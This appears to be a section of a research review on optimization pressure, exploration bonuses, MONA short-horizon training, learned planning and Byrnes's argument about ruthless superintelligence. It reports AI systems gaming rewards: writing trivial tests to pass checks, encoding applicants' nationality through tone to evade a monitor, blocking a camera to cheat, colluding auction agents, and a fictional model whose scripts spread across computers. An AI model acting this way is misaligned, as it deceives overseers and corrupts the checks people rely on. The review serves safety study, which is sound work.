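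*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) describes another approach, which is to keep training the world model on the real results of following the planner's proposals. This corrects the model's errors in the situations those proposals lead to. The Go experiments suggest that a few rounds of such corrections may not find all the errors.

Developers can also measure when extra search starts to make results worse. Tian and colleagues suggest running the planner on about 50 problems and carrying out its plan after every round. For best-of-n, developers can check the winning answers at several sample sizes with a more reliable scorer. Measuring this is harder when failures are rare or when trying out a plan is dangerous.

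### When more search is safe

More search is much safer when the scorer never accepts a wrong answer. A proof checker comes close, because it verifies every step of a formal proof. If a model has a one-in-10,000 chance of writing a valid proof, 10,000 attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one, and 50,000 have a 99.3% chance. The extra attempts don't make the checker more likely to accept an invalid proof. Stroebl and colleagues point out that wrongly rejecting some correct answers is a smaller problem, since the model can usually try again.

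Accurate scoring also made a large difference in the robot experiments. As the number of candidates grew in a task of placing a frying pan, the rate of safe completion stayed near zero with noisy predictions but reached 100% with accurate ones.

Even an exact checker guarantees only the property it checks. A proof checker can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement matches what its author meant. If someone leaves out a condition and makes the statement trivial, a wider search may find the trivial proof sooner. The attempts themselves also have to be harmless. Failed proofs do no harm, but a robot that tests its plans in a real kitchen may break something before it finds a plan that works.

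## Exploration bonuses and curiosity

A reinforcement learner has to try actions with uncertain results, because it learns only from the actions it has taken. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 0.5, while another gives 1 nine times out of ten and 0 otherwise, but gave 0 on its first trial. A learner that always repeats the action with the best average so far will never try the second one again, and will get 0.4 less reward per step than the second action gives on average.

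The simplest remedy is to act at random some of the time, but this works only if rewards are common. In the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to collect keys and avoid traps, random actions earn a reward about once in half a million steps, according to *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018). Designers therefore often add an *exploration bonus*, an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, and train the learner to maximize the sum of the original reward and the bonus.

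### Counting visits

The most direct bonus depends on N, the number of times the learner has been in a situation:

bonus = β / √N

where β sets its size. Uncertainty about an average shrinks at the same rate as observations accumulate. In *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016) set β to 0.05 and added 0.01 to the count to avoid dividing by zero. A new situation then earns 0.5. The bonus falls to 0.05 after one visit, 0.005 after 100 and 0.0005 after 10,000.

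Exact game screens rarely repeat, so real counts are almost always zero. The researchers instead used a model that estimates how likely each screen is. If seeing a screen once raises its estimated probability from p to p′, its *pseudo-count* is

p(1 − p′) / (p′ − p)

A rise in a screen's predicted probability from 1% to 1.98% gives a pseudo-count of 1, and a rise from 1% to 1.099% gives 10. A screen that resembles many earlier ones counts as familiar even if it is new. Most earlier programs scored close to zero on *Montezuma's Revenge*. A program with this bonus learned within 50 million frames to move reliably through 15 of the first level's 24 rooms.

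### How a bonus changes local search

A bonus can keep a local search moving after the score alone would have stopped it. The help desk's climb from plan 3 ended at plan 6 because plan 7 scores lower. Suppose the company adds 20 points to any plan it has never tried. Plan 7 now totals 77, which beats plan 6's 65, so the company moves on. Plan 8 totals 68, plan 9 totals 90 and plan 10 totals 120, so the company continues to the exploit at plan 10. With a bonus of 15 points, it would try plan 7, then return to plan 6 and stay there.

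This search never compares more than three plans at a time, so it is nothing like an argmax search. But the bonus leads it through plans 7 and 8, which are worse than plan 6 by both proxy score and true value, and from there ordinary climbing can take it to plans with higher proxy scores. The bonus is also the same whether a plan is untried because nobody thought of it or because it looked dangerous.

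### Rewarding surprise

Another approach rewards the learner for reaching situations it predicts badly. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) trained a network to predict the result of each action and made the bonus proportional to

‖predicted result − actual result‖²

The bonus shrinks as the predictions improve. If the network had to predict every pixel, leaves moving in a breeze would keep the bonus high. It therefore predicts a summary of the image, which is trained on the task of working out which action the agent just took. Details unrelated to the agent's actions don't help with that task, so the summary tends to leave them out.

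In a maze from the game Doom with a single reward 270 steps away, the agent reached the reward every time with the bonus and never without it. Another agent, which received no reward from the game, crossed more than 30% of the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* It learned to kill and dodge enemies, perhaps because dying cut it off from new parts of the level.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, tested this kind of bonus in 54 environments without any game reward. The best version scored higher than random play in 75% of the Atari games, though curious agents did worse than random in a few. The researchers suggest that game designers tend to place points where exploring players will find them, so the result may not carry over to environments that nobody designed for exploration.

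The researchers also removed the signal that a game had ended, so dying mattered only because it sent the agent back to a familiar starting area. When curious agents played both sides of Pong, their rallies became so long that they reached a limit of the emulator, the software running the game. The emulator then began cycling through random background colours and stopped responding to the agents' actions.

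### The noisy television

Prediction-error bonuses fail when outcomes are random, which is known as the *noisy-TV problem*. Suppose a television shows one of two pictures at random, coded as 0 and 1. The best prediction is 0.5, so the squared error stays at 0.25 however long the agent watches. The agent earns a total bonus of 250 for watching for a thousand steps, while the bonus for exploring a corridor soon runs out. Prediction error is a proxy for learning something new, and an agent that keeps watching the television is exploiting that proxy.

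Burda and colleagues tested this literally by adding a television to a maze, along with an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, though some agents eventually reached the goal consistently. Pathak and colleagues' method had coped well when white noise covered 40% of the image, because the agent's actions didn't affect the noise. But *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) explains that the method is vulnerable to noise that the agent's actions can trigger.

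A fix from 1991 rewards the agent for improving its predictions instead of for prediction error. The agent then soon stops getting reward for watching the television, because it can't get better at predicting it. But measuring improvement takes a lot of computation in large systems.

*Random network distillation* instead gives the agent a prediction problem with no randomness in it. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) gave one network random weights and never changed them. They trained a second network to reproduce the first one's output for every screen the agent saw, and used its error as the bonus. The error is high for unfamiliar screens and falls with training.

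On *Montezuma's Revenge* this agent averaged 8,152 points, compared with 2,497 without a bonus and 4,753 for an average human player. A similar agent with a bonus for errors in predicting the next screen scored only 400, because it kept going back and forth between two rooms. The game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random, so an agent near a doorway couldn't predict which room it would be in next, and it kept earning the bonus there as it would from a noisy television.

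Once the more successful agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that dangerous situations stay novel because they are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience. If so, a novelty bonus can draw an agent towards danger even though nothing in the reward favours harm.

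The bonus helped less with long plans. The first level has four keys and six doors, and each key works once. To finish, the player has to give up the points for opening two easy doors and save the keys for the last two doors, which the agent rarely did.

### Returning before exploring

Instead of a bonus, the method in *Go-Explore* (2019) uses an archive of situations it has reached, grouping similar screens together. In each round, it picks an entry, restores the game to that point, briefly takes random actions, and adds anything new to the archive. In one version, the chance of picking an entry is proportional to 1/√(visits + 1), so an entry with 99 visits is a tenth as likely to be picked as one with none.

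Saving progress makes long sequences of actions much easier to find. Suppose that a goal lies behind ten obstacles and random actions have a 1% chance of passing each. Starting from the beginning every time would take about 10²⁰ attempts on average, while resuming from the furthest point reached would take about 1,000. This kind of search is therefore more likely than ordinary hill climbing to find an exploit that needs many exact actions before it yields any reward.

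Go-Explore completed the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge* in 57 of 100 runs using purely random actions. In 51 of those, the highest-scoring sequence of actions used a little-known bug that lets the player stay indefinitely in the treasure room, where gems worth 1,000 points keep appearing.

In *First return, then explore* (2020), Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues also tested Go-Explore on a simulated robot arm that earned a reward only for putting an object on a particular shelf. The method reliably found solutions within 20 million frames, while a standard algorithm with a count-based bonus found none in two billion.

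### Agents that must try everything

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) examines how much exploration an agent needs to be certain of eventually becoming optimal in any environment a computer could simulate. "Optimal" here means doing as well as possible from the agent's current position, so an agent stuck in a trap can count as optimal.

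They proved that such an agent has to keep trying everything. Suppose it has pressed a certain button ten times without benefit. Some possible environment matches everything it has seen but gives the maximum reward forever after the eleventh press. An agent with this guarantee can't ignore that possibility, so it has to press again. The same argument applies after any number of presses. If each press has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, it has a 37% chance of surviving 100 presses and a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000.

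The theorem covers any event, including the agent's destruction. With probability 1, the event either happens or eventually becomes impossible for the agent to bring about. An agent that can no longer do anything that might destroy it has probably lost many other abilities too, so the researchers call it incapacitated. The proof assumes that the real environment offers no way to earn nearly maximal rewards forever.

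Much theoretical work avoids this problem by assuming that an agent can recover from every mistake, which isn't guaranteed in the real world. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried it, so he could never be sure he wasn't missing something wonderful.

AIXI, the idealized planner that compares every plan, is not guaranteed to become optimal and may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between a safe action that always gives a reward of 0.5 and another that may start giving a reward of 1 at some unknown time. After a failed trial at step 100, the chance that the second action will ever give that reward is about 1 in 103. With future rewards discounted by 10% per step, another trial is worth at most 0.455, so the agent sticks with the safe action. In this example, an agent that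 maximizes expected reward explores less than one that must eventually become optimal.

The theorem applies to agents that run forever and rule nothing out. No practical system has such a guarantee, and a system whose exploration bonus fades will leave many things untried. The result is better read as a reason not to aim for the guarantee than as a prediction about existing systems.

### Letting a mentor explore

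Cohen and colleagues propose the weaker goal of doing at least as well as a mentor. Their agent, Mentee, never explores by itself. It hands control to the mentor with a probability that grows with how much it expects to learn, and otherwise takes the action with the highest expected reward. They prove that the probability of handing over control falls to zero and that Mentee's performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's.

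They tested an approximation on a ten-by-ten grid with hidden traps. An agent that fell into a trap received a reward of −30 on every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7% of steps and outscored it. Mentee also outscored three agents of the kind covered by the theorem, which explored until they fell into traps.

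Vanessa Kosoy studied a simpler setting with a limited number of situations, all fully visible to the agent. Her agent takes an action in a situation only if it has seen the mentor take it there. If the mentor always has some chance of choosing the best action, the agent's total loss compared with always acting optimally is finite.

Mentee is guaranteed to explore as safely as its mentor, but it could still enter a trap while pursuing reward if it wrongly expected an action to be safe.

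### Exploration in language models

Language models usually explore by sampling several answers to each problem. An *entropy bonus* rewards a model for spreading its probability over more options. Entropy is

−Σ p ln p

which is 0.69 nats for two equally likely options and 0.06 if one of them has a 99% chance. For n options, entropy equals ln n minus the KL divergence from a uniform distribution. An entropy bonus is therefore a KL penalty whose reference point is choosing uniformly at random, and it can pull against a penalty that ties the policy to its base model.

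The wider clipping described earlier works differently, by letting rare successes become common faster. Training for pass@k gives extra weight to problems the model rarely solves. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, a small increase in s raises pass@k by

k(1 − s)ᵏ⁻¹

times as much. With k at 8, this multiplier is about 7.5 when s is 1%, but only 0.06 when s is 50%. If the verifier has a flaw, the same weighting strengthens a rare exploit on a hard problem.

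*Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) points out that such changes to the objective give developers little control over what a model explores. Its method adds a short hint to some attempts, such as "Pythagorean theorem" or "generating functions". Another model writes the hints and doesn't have to solve the problem. For example, a hint might make a useful approach appear once in ten attempts instead of once in 1,000. Training then makes the successful answers more likely without the hint.

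They trained a four-billion-parameter model and measured its average accuracy on five sets of maths problems:

| Training | Attempts per problem | Accuracy | Tokens used (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.2% | – |
| GRPO | 8 | 45.4% | 10.8 |
| GRPO | 16 | 47.0% | 22.0 |
| GRPO | 32 | 48.7% | 44.7 |
| GRPO | 64 | 45.1% | 87.6 |
| With hints | 8 | 48.9% | 9.0 |

Using hints matched the best ordinary result with a fifth of the tokens and about a third of the training compute. Randomly chosen hints worked better than those ranked most helpful, so Lee and colleagues attribute the gain to variety rather than to the quality of any one hint. Drawing more samples alone stopped helping after 32. These results measure accuracy, so they don't show whether the training produced solutions new to the base model.

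None of these methods rewards a model for reaching unfamiliar situations in the world. An entropy bonus depends on the model's current probabilities and doesn't fall as the model repeats itself, so it has no equivalent of a visit count. A model that tries an unusual proof changes nothing outside the training program. The difference is smaller when the model's text includes commands to other software, because more varied text then means more varied actions.

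### Where exploration happens and when it ends

Most of the exploration described here took place in games and simulators, where a mistake wastes only computing time. *Go-Explore* predicts that most applications of reinforcement learning will start in simulation for the foreseeable future, because learning directly on a robot is slow and can be unsafe or damage the robot. Cohen and colleagues compare this with childhood, when parents try to keep the surroundings safe enough that a child can recover from most mistakes.

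Bonuses also tend to fade as situations become familiar. When Pathak and colleagues trained a curiosity-driven agent further on a *Mario* level it couldn't get past, the bonus fell almost to zero and the agent's play slowly got worse. Go-Explore drops exploration in its second phase. That phase starts from the best sequences found in the first and trains a policy on the game's score alone, so the finished policy may not seek novelty.

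Training can still keep what exploration found. The researchers had to filter out the sequences that used the treasure-room bug before the second phase, since training on the score would not have discouraged it. Exploration bonuses also don't always fade. A bonus for prediction error never runs out when an agent watches television static, because the static remains unpredictable.

A system that keeps learning after deployment has to explore among real customers or machines. One proposal, which Cohen and colleagues mention in their review of safe exploration, is to allow only actions from which the system can probably return to its current state. That would permit many useful experiments, but it requires knowing in advance which actions are reversible.

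## Longer horizons and general planning ability

A system's *planning horizon* is how many steps ahead it evaluates consequences. With three options at each step, there are 59,049 plans of 10 steps and about 10¹⁹ plans of 40 steps. Longer plans can also include behaviour that shorter ones can't. For example, if an exploit needs 12 particular actions in a row, no 10-step plan contains it, but roughly 660 trillion of the 40-step plans do.

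Checking every 40-step plan would still be impractical, so a longer horizon doesn't turn a system into an argmax searcher. General planning ability narrows the search. A planner that can identify the right three intermediate goals can solve four 10-step problems in sequence, and has to compare only about 236,000 plans.

A longer horizon also changes which plans are worth choosing. Suppose the help desk's software earns 10 points a week for ordinary work. It could instead spend the first week changing how the company counts closed tickets, earning nothing that week but 15 points in every later week.

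| Horizon | Points from ordinary work | Points from changing the count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 10 | 0 |
| 3 weeks | 30 | 30 |
| 4 weeks | 40 | 45 |
| 10 weeks | 100 | 135 |

With the same rewards and options, software that plans four weeks ahead has an incentive to tamper with the count, but software that plans only one or two weeks ahead does not.

### Training with a short horizon

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, turned this observation into a training method. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning increases the total reward over a whole episode, so it strengthens early actions that make later rewards easier to get. MONA strengthens an action only according to

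immediate reward + overseer's approval

where the approval is an overseer's prediction of how useful the action will be later. The overseer makes this prediction without seeing what the action led to. The trained system can still follow long plans, but it has no incentive to learn plans whose steps the overseer wouldn't expect to help.

The researchers tested MONA on exploits that need at least two steps. In a coding task, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write one trivial test ten times. For a list-sorting problem, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA earned less reward but wrote programs that did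 better on separate, high-quality tests. Both models tried such exploits during training, but MONA didn't reinforce them.

In a loan task, a model summarized each application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. In the researchers' data, cash flow predicted the expected decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. The model gained one point for matching the expected decision and lost one otherwise, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4. The MONA model reached about that level. The ordinary model scored higher by describing English applicants, whose expected decision was always rejection, in a more negative tone, then basing its decision on the tone. A monitor that checked for mentions of nationality found almost nothing to penalize.

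In the last task, an agent on a small grid was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, but the agent could block the camera with a box and then push in two. The longer the agent's horizon, the more often it did this. When the researchers made the camera harder to block, the agent could have a longer horizon without cheating. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports from the published data that an ordinary agent cheated in 91.5% of episodes and a MONA agent in none.

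### What a short horizon costs

MONA's main drawback is that it also gives up good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's "move 37" against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, whose mistakes they expect people to catch and fix.

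MONA can still improve on imitation. It provably does at least as well as an expert if the approval for each action equals the reward that the expert would go on to earn after it.

The approval must not depend on real results. In one version of the loan task, the researchers based approval on the decision a separate, fixed model made after reading the summary. The trained model learned to influence that decision through its tone, and the exploit came back. Heath replaced the perfect approval in the grid task with the predictions of small classifiers. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it did the intended task in only 11.9% of episodes, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. That run lasted 1,536 training steps, while the original experiment lasted about a million, so the agent may have learned too little to cheat.

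MONA doesn't prevent single-step exploits, such as code that looks up the expected answer to each test. It also can't guarantee that a system won't happen upon a longer exploit whose first step earns approval.

A long horizon doesn't guarantee that training will settle on an exploit, either, even one the agents have tried. In another experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and both could have earned more by taking turns to win at very low prices. Ordinary reinforcement learning over the whole series gave them a reason to do so. They tried several ways of coordinating, including hiding their spending limits in their opening bids, but always went back to competing. The researchers suspect that the training set-up was at fault.

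### Planning inside trained networks

A short horizon in training doesn't limit how far ahead the trained system can plan. Language models learn by predicting one token at a time, yet they write coherent paragraphs. Conjecture suggested that training may even create a search process inside a network.

A 2019 paper by Hubinger and others introduced the term *mesa-optimizer* for a trained system that pursues goals through its own internal reasoning. Those goals may differ from the objective it was trained on. Such a system would weaken the argument from local search, because small steps in training would no longer limit how widely the system searches for plans.

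The best evidence of learned planning comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that had no built-in search program or explicit model of the game. The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from the network's internal activity where it would push each box. The probes showed a plan growing forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time, with the network replacing routes that turned out to be blocked. The researchers could also steer the agent onto a different route by editing the plan inside the network.

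In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. Their network had only 1.29 million parameters. It had learned to get more time to plan by sometimes walking in circles before a push it couldn't undo, even though every step reduced its reward. Its plan changed 60% faster while it circled.

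Whether this counts as search depends on the definition. Taufeeque and colleagues use the word only for generating several plans, predicting their results and choosing the best. They found no sign that the network assigned a value to each plan, though they have low confidence in this negative result. The network may instead keep improving a single plan. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues later traced how the same network backtracks from a blocked path and switches to another, and they identified the connections that lengthen a plan. The network had trained on 10-by-10 boards, but strengthening these connections by 40% let it solve a 40-by-40 level.

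Chess networks look less far ahead. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examined Leela Chess Zero's network without its tree search. On hard puzzles that the network solved, the researchers could predict from its activity, with 92% accuracy, the move it should make after the opponent's reply. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found traces of the player's fourth move, counting the current one as the first. Accuracy was low for that move, and Cruz thinks it is near the network's limit. The network also considered alternative lines of play.

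Researchers have looked for planning in language models by studying how they write rhyming couplets. A model that plans should select a rhyme before it starts the second line, and should choose the earlier words in that line to lead up to it. *What's the plan?* (2026) tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and found that changing a model's internal activity at the end of the first line could change both the final rhyme and the words before it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found that the larger Qwen3 models prepared a rhyme in advance, but found little sign that they chose earlier words to suit it. In *Where's the Plan?* (2026), only the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models showed a clear sign of planning at the line break, while Gemma-3 models showed one at every size.

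Local training can therefore produce planning that nobody designed. The plans covered about 50 steps of a puzzle, a few chess moves or one line of verse, and each concerned the task at hand. None of these studies found a network planning towards a goal of its own that conflicted with its training. The studies looked for plans in a network's internal activity, but a language model that writes out its reasoning can keep extending a plan as it writes.

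### Models that set up searches outside themselves

A model that can't search widely may be able to write a program that can. Veedrac's *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* describes a fictional language model that has no goals or memory and can think coherently for the equivalent of about ten seconds. A user asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, it writes a short script that prompts the model for a list of ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs all the code.

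In the story, the user reads the script and doesn't run it. Veedrac then imagines what could have happened if the user had run it. The script might have crashed, or placed some unwanted orders. But one of the many copies of the model might also have written code to fix the poor coordination between copies. Later copies could have added a shared database, spread to other computers and shut down duplicates, until the whole structure was a powerful search for paperclips. The underlying model would be no smarter and would still have no goals, since it wrote the script only because the script was a good answer to the question.

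The story is a thought experiment. The search grows only if the code works, someone runs it without reading it, and the computer lets it reach other machines. But the story's point about safety doesn't depend on its ending. Checking that a model has no goals of its own isn't enough if people run the programs it writes, because those programs can search for ways to achieve goals.

Developers already use language models to run searches. In AlphaEvolve, people designed the search and the model only proposed changes to programs. Microsoft's *Rethinking Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) tested letting the model design the search too. Its method, Open-Ended Optimization, fixes the objective, the budget, the data and the permitted actions, and lets the model decide how to gather evidence, what to revise, which candidates to keep and when to stop.

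With GPT-5.5 running it, this open-ended method won 12 of 14 comparisons with two fixed procedures, tied one and narrowly lost one. One of those procedures, SkillOpt, allowed only edits of limited size. The open-ended method used a median of about a third of SkillOpt's token budget. A single rewrite without feedback couldn't account for the gains, so the model was improving its work through trial and error. The advantage depended on the model's ability. A mid-level model did better with SkillOpt, and a weak one couldn't use the open-ended method at all.

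Practical optimizers may not keep taking small steps as models improve. SkillOpt limited the size of edits by design, which helped a weaker model, but developers will have reason to remove such limits for stronger ones. However, removing the fixed procedure left the limits on budget and permitted actions in place, and it changed the course of the search more consistently than it changed the final behaviour.

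### A rare point in a huge space

An example from mathematics shows how far a locally trained model can reach. The Jacobian conjecture is, roughly, that if a map built from polynomials scales volume by the same nonzero factor everywhere, then another polynomial map can undo it. By July 2026, a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had shown that this is false in three or more dimensions. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, the mathematician Terence Tao (July 2026) noted that people can verify the counterexample extremely quickly but that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it.

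Brute force is hopeless for problems of this kind. Three polynomials in three variables, each of degree at most five, have 168 coefficients in total. Even if each coefficient can only be −1, 0 or 1, there are about 10⁸⁰ combinations.

Small training steps therefore don't confine a model to answers near those that people have already found. The model also didn't need anything like an argmax search, because its knowledge and reasoning could steer it towards a tiny part of the space of possible answers. The scorer was exact in this case, so reaching a rare point produced a discovery. With a flawed scorer, the same ability could find exploits that random sampling would never reach. The example is weaker evidence about long plans in the world, where a system can't check each idea as easily.

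### Byrnes's argument about capability and ruthlessness

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes (2026) argues that artificial superintelligence (ASI) will have to search broadly. An AI acting at random would almost never manage to run innovative companies for years or invent new sciences by itself, so something must explain how an ASI finds the right actions. Byrnes thinks only two explanations work in practice. Either the AI imitates skilled people, or it is *consequentialist*, meaning that it has desires about the future and searches for actions that fulfil them.

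Byrnes expects such a search to be ruthless unless its designers find a way to prevent it, and nobody yet knows how. It would turn the aim of making someone happy into maximizing the chance that they are happy, perhaps by drugging them. It would turn "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying".

Byrnes thinks today's language models get nearly all their abilities from imitating people, and that this is why they aren't ruthless by default. Among other evidence, he cites Yue and colleagues' finding that base models can already solve most problems that reinforcement learning makes them better at. He argues that if language models keep relying on imitation, they will never get far beyond human knowledge and some other kind of AI will, and that if developers do get language models that far, it will be by adding consequentialist search. He expects the first outcome but thinks both lead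 to ruthless AI.

In the comments, Byrnes supports this with a thought experiment in which millions of language models are sealed in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. To build up new sciences as humanity did, the models would have to keep updating their weights with their own discoveries. They would need some way to select which ideas to keep, and if they kept whatever seemed right, their errors would accumulate. Byrnes argues that the selection would therefore have to depend on results. Over the centuries, what the models learned this way would replace what they had learned from people.

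Commenters asked why there should be only two explanations. Byrnes replied that if another approach could plausibly lead to superintelligence, many people would be working on it and he would have heard of it. That is a reason to doubt that a third approach exists, but it doesn't rule out one, or a mixture of the two. One commenter noted that people learn a great deal from observations that surprise them, which is neither imitation nor a dangerous kind of goal-seeking. Another pointed out that reinforcement learning is a growing share of language-model training, so papers that found it added little may soon be out of date.

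The Jacobian counterexample also weakens the argument somewhat. Byrnes allows that language models can go one small step beyond what people have done, and a single counterexample is a much smaller advance than a new science. But it suggests that systems can combine imitation and search to varying degrees, whereas the argument is about systems that use the full power of consequentialism. Experiments are needed to determine how ruthless a system becomes at a given point between pure imitation and full consequentialism.

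Byrnes names some results that would count against his view. He would definitely be confused if a company trained a language model from random weights by reinforcement learning, with no imitation, and the model wasn't ruthless. He would probably be confused if training changed a model's reasoning so much that it no longer resembled any language, and the model still wasn't ruthless. He might be confused if trained models produced results that their base models had a one-in-10¹⁰⁰ chance of producing, even with sophisticated sampling.

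### Planning that keeps its values

The main alternative is that a system can plan well while keeping the goals and limits it learned from people. Humans are the obvious example, since they planned well enough to build civilization and most of them aren't ruthless. Byrnes agrees about humans, but credits their lack of ruthlessness to social instincts that evolution built into the brain's reward system. He thinks an equivalent for AI probably exists and is trying to find one.

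One commenter puts the chance above 50% that developers can keep a model's character decent by continuing to train it on good character as it learns. The commenter argues that a model that already has good values would interpret new experiences through them, choose goals that fit them, and notice when success at a goal did harm. Byrnes replies that the pressure to get results would override those values if the learning went on long enough. The two are partly talking about different systems. The sealed box runs for thousands of years without human input, while developers can inspect a real system, correct it and add character training at every stage.

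Another commenter points out that a planner maximizes its own internal estimate of value, which could depend on learned concepts such as obedience or prudence. A long search might then find plans that only seem obedient, just as planners can find plans that exploit errors in a world model. But a planner that keeps exploiting such errors won't work well in the real world. Developers will therefore have to build planners that resist these errors if they want them to be useful, and the same techniques might protect the learned concepts too.

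A learned preference for caution can overrule an optimizer's successful planning. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied the chess network that Jenner and colleagues had examined. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which the network's middle layers found the winning move but its final layers replaced that move with another, usually a quieter one. In 97.0% of these, the network's own estimate of its winning chances was higher for the move it rejected. When the researchers steered the network away from its preference for safe play, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

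That preference, though, came from self-play rather than from people. It was also a mistake by the standard of the network's own training, which would have put almost all the weight on the winning move. Further training might remove it, so a limit that reduces reward is fragile.

An accident in the loan experiment is more relevant to human-like training. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues mistakenly reversed the monitor's reward, which meant the model was rewarded for mentioning nationality. It still left nationality out of its summaries and signalled it through tone. The researchers think the model was reluctant to mention nationality before reinforcement learning began. That reluctance survived training that rewarded the opposite, but it affected only what the model wrote. The model kept using nationality to decide who got a loan.

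## Optimization pressure in frontier training and deployment

AI companies have increased the optimization pressure on their models by shifting computing power towards reinforcement learning, giving models longer tasks, and running many copies at once. Whether this leads to more exploits is harder to measure, partly because companies rarely publish how they trained a model. In the broadest recent comparison, from December 2026, some of the strongest models cheated least.

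### Compute for reinforcement learning

Until about 2023, language models improved mainly through *pre-training*, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. OpenAI increased pre-training by a factor of a million between GPT-1 and GPT-4, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. Since then, much of the progress has come from reinforcement learning. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of gains came from further training of that model.

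Few figures are available on how compute is split between pre-training and reinforcement learning. Cursor, which makes coding tools, disclosed that it used more compute on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than on pre-training the base model. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports this and concludes that the same is true of the leading laboratories, but one coding model is weak evidence for that.

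Reinforcement learning's share of spending may also differ from its share of compute. Epoch AI assumes that reinforcement learning uses only 5% to 20% of a chip's peak speed, compared with 15% to 35% for pre-training, because much of the work is generating text. At the midpoints of these ranges, the same number of calculations costs twice as much in reinforcement learning as in pre-training.

Returns to this spending eventually level off. Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted an S-shaped curve to the pass rate on held-out problems as compute, C, increased:

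R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)ᴮ)

Here R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute that produces half the total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. The experiments took more than 400,000 GPU hours, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). As an invented example, suppose that a model starts at 20%, its ceiling is 70%, C_mid is 10,000 GPU hours and B is 1:

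| Compute (GPU hours) | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 24.5% |
| 10,000 | 45.0% |
| 100,000 | 65.5% |
| 1 million | 69.5% |

The last tenfold increase adds only four points. Further training on the same problems therefore yields little, but the ceiling is specific to the model and training recipe. In the same experiments, a larger model needed only a sixth as much reinforcement learning compute to match and then pass one with eight billion parameters. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds that the plateau usually appears late, at a stage most training runs never reach. Before that, a straight line in the logarithm of compute fits about as well as a curve that levels off. Both reliably predicted maths results at up to twice the compute, but they were less reliable for coding and planning.

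A policy can also keep changing while its pass rate stays flat. Suppose a model passes 70% of the time, with honest solutions in 65% of attempts and exploits in 5%. If further training changed these to 40% and 30%, the pass rate would still be 70%. Many recipes for reasoning models have dropped the KL penalty, so nothing in their objective discourages such a shift.

### Longer tasks

METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person would need, so the horizon describes the difficulty of the work, not how long a model can run unattended or how many steps it plans ahead. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that GPT-5, whose horizon was 2 hours and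 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks near that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

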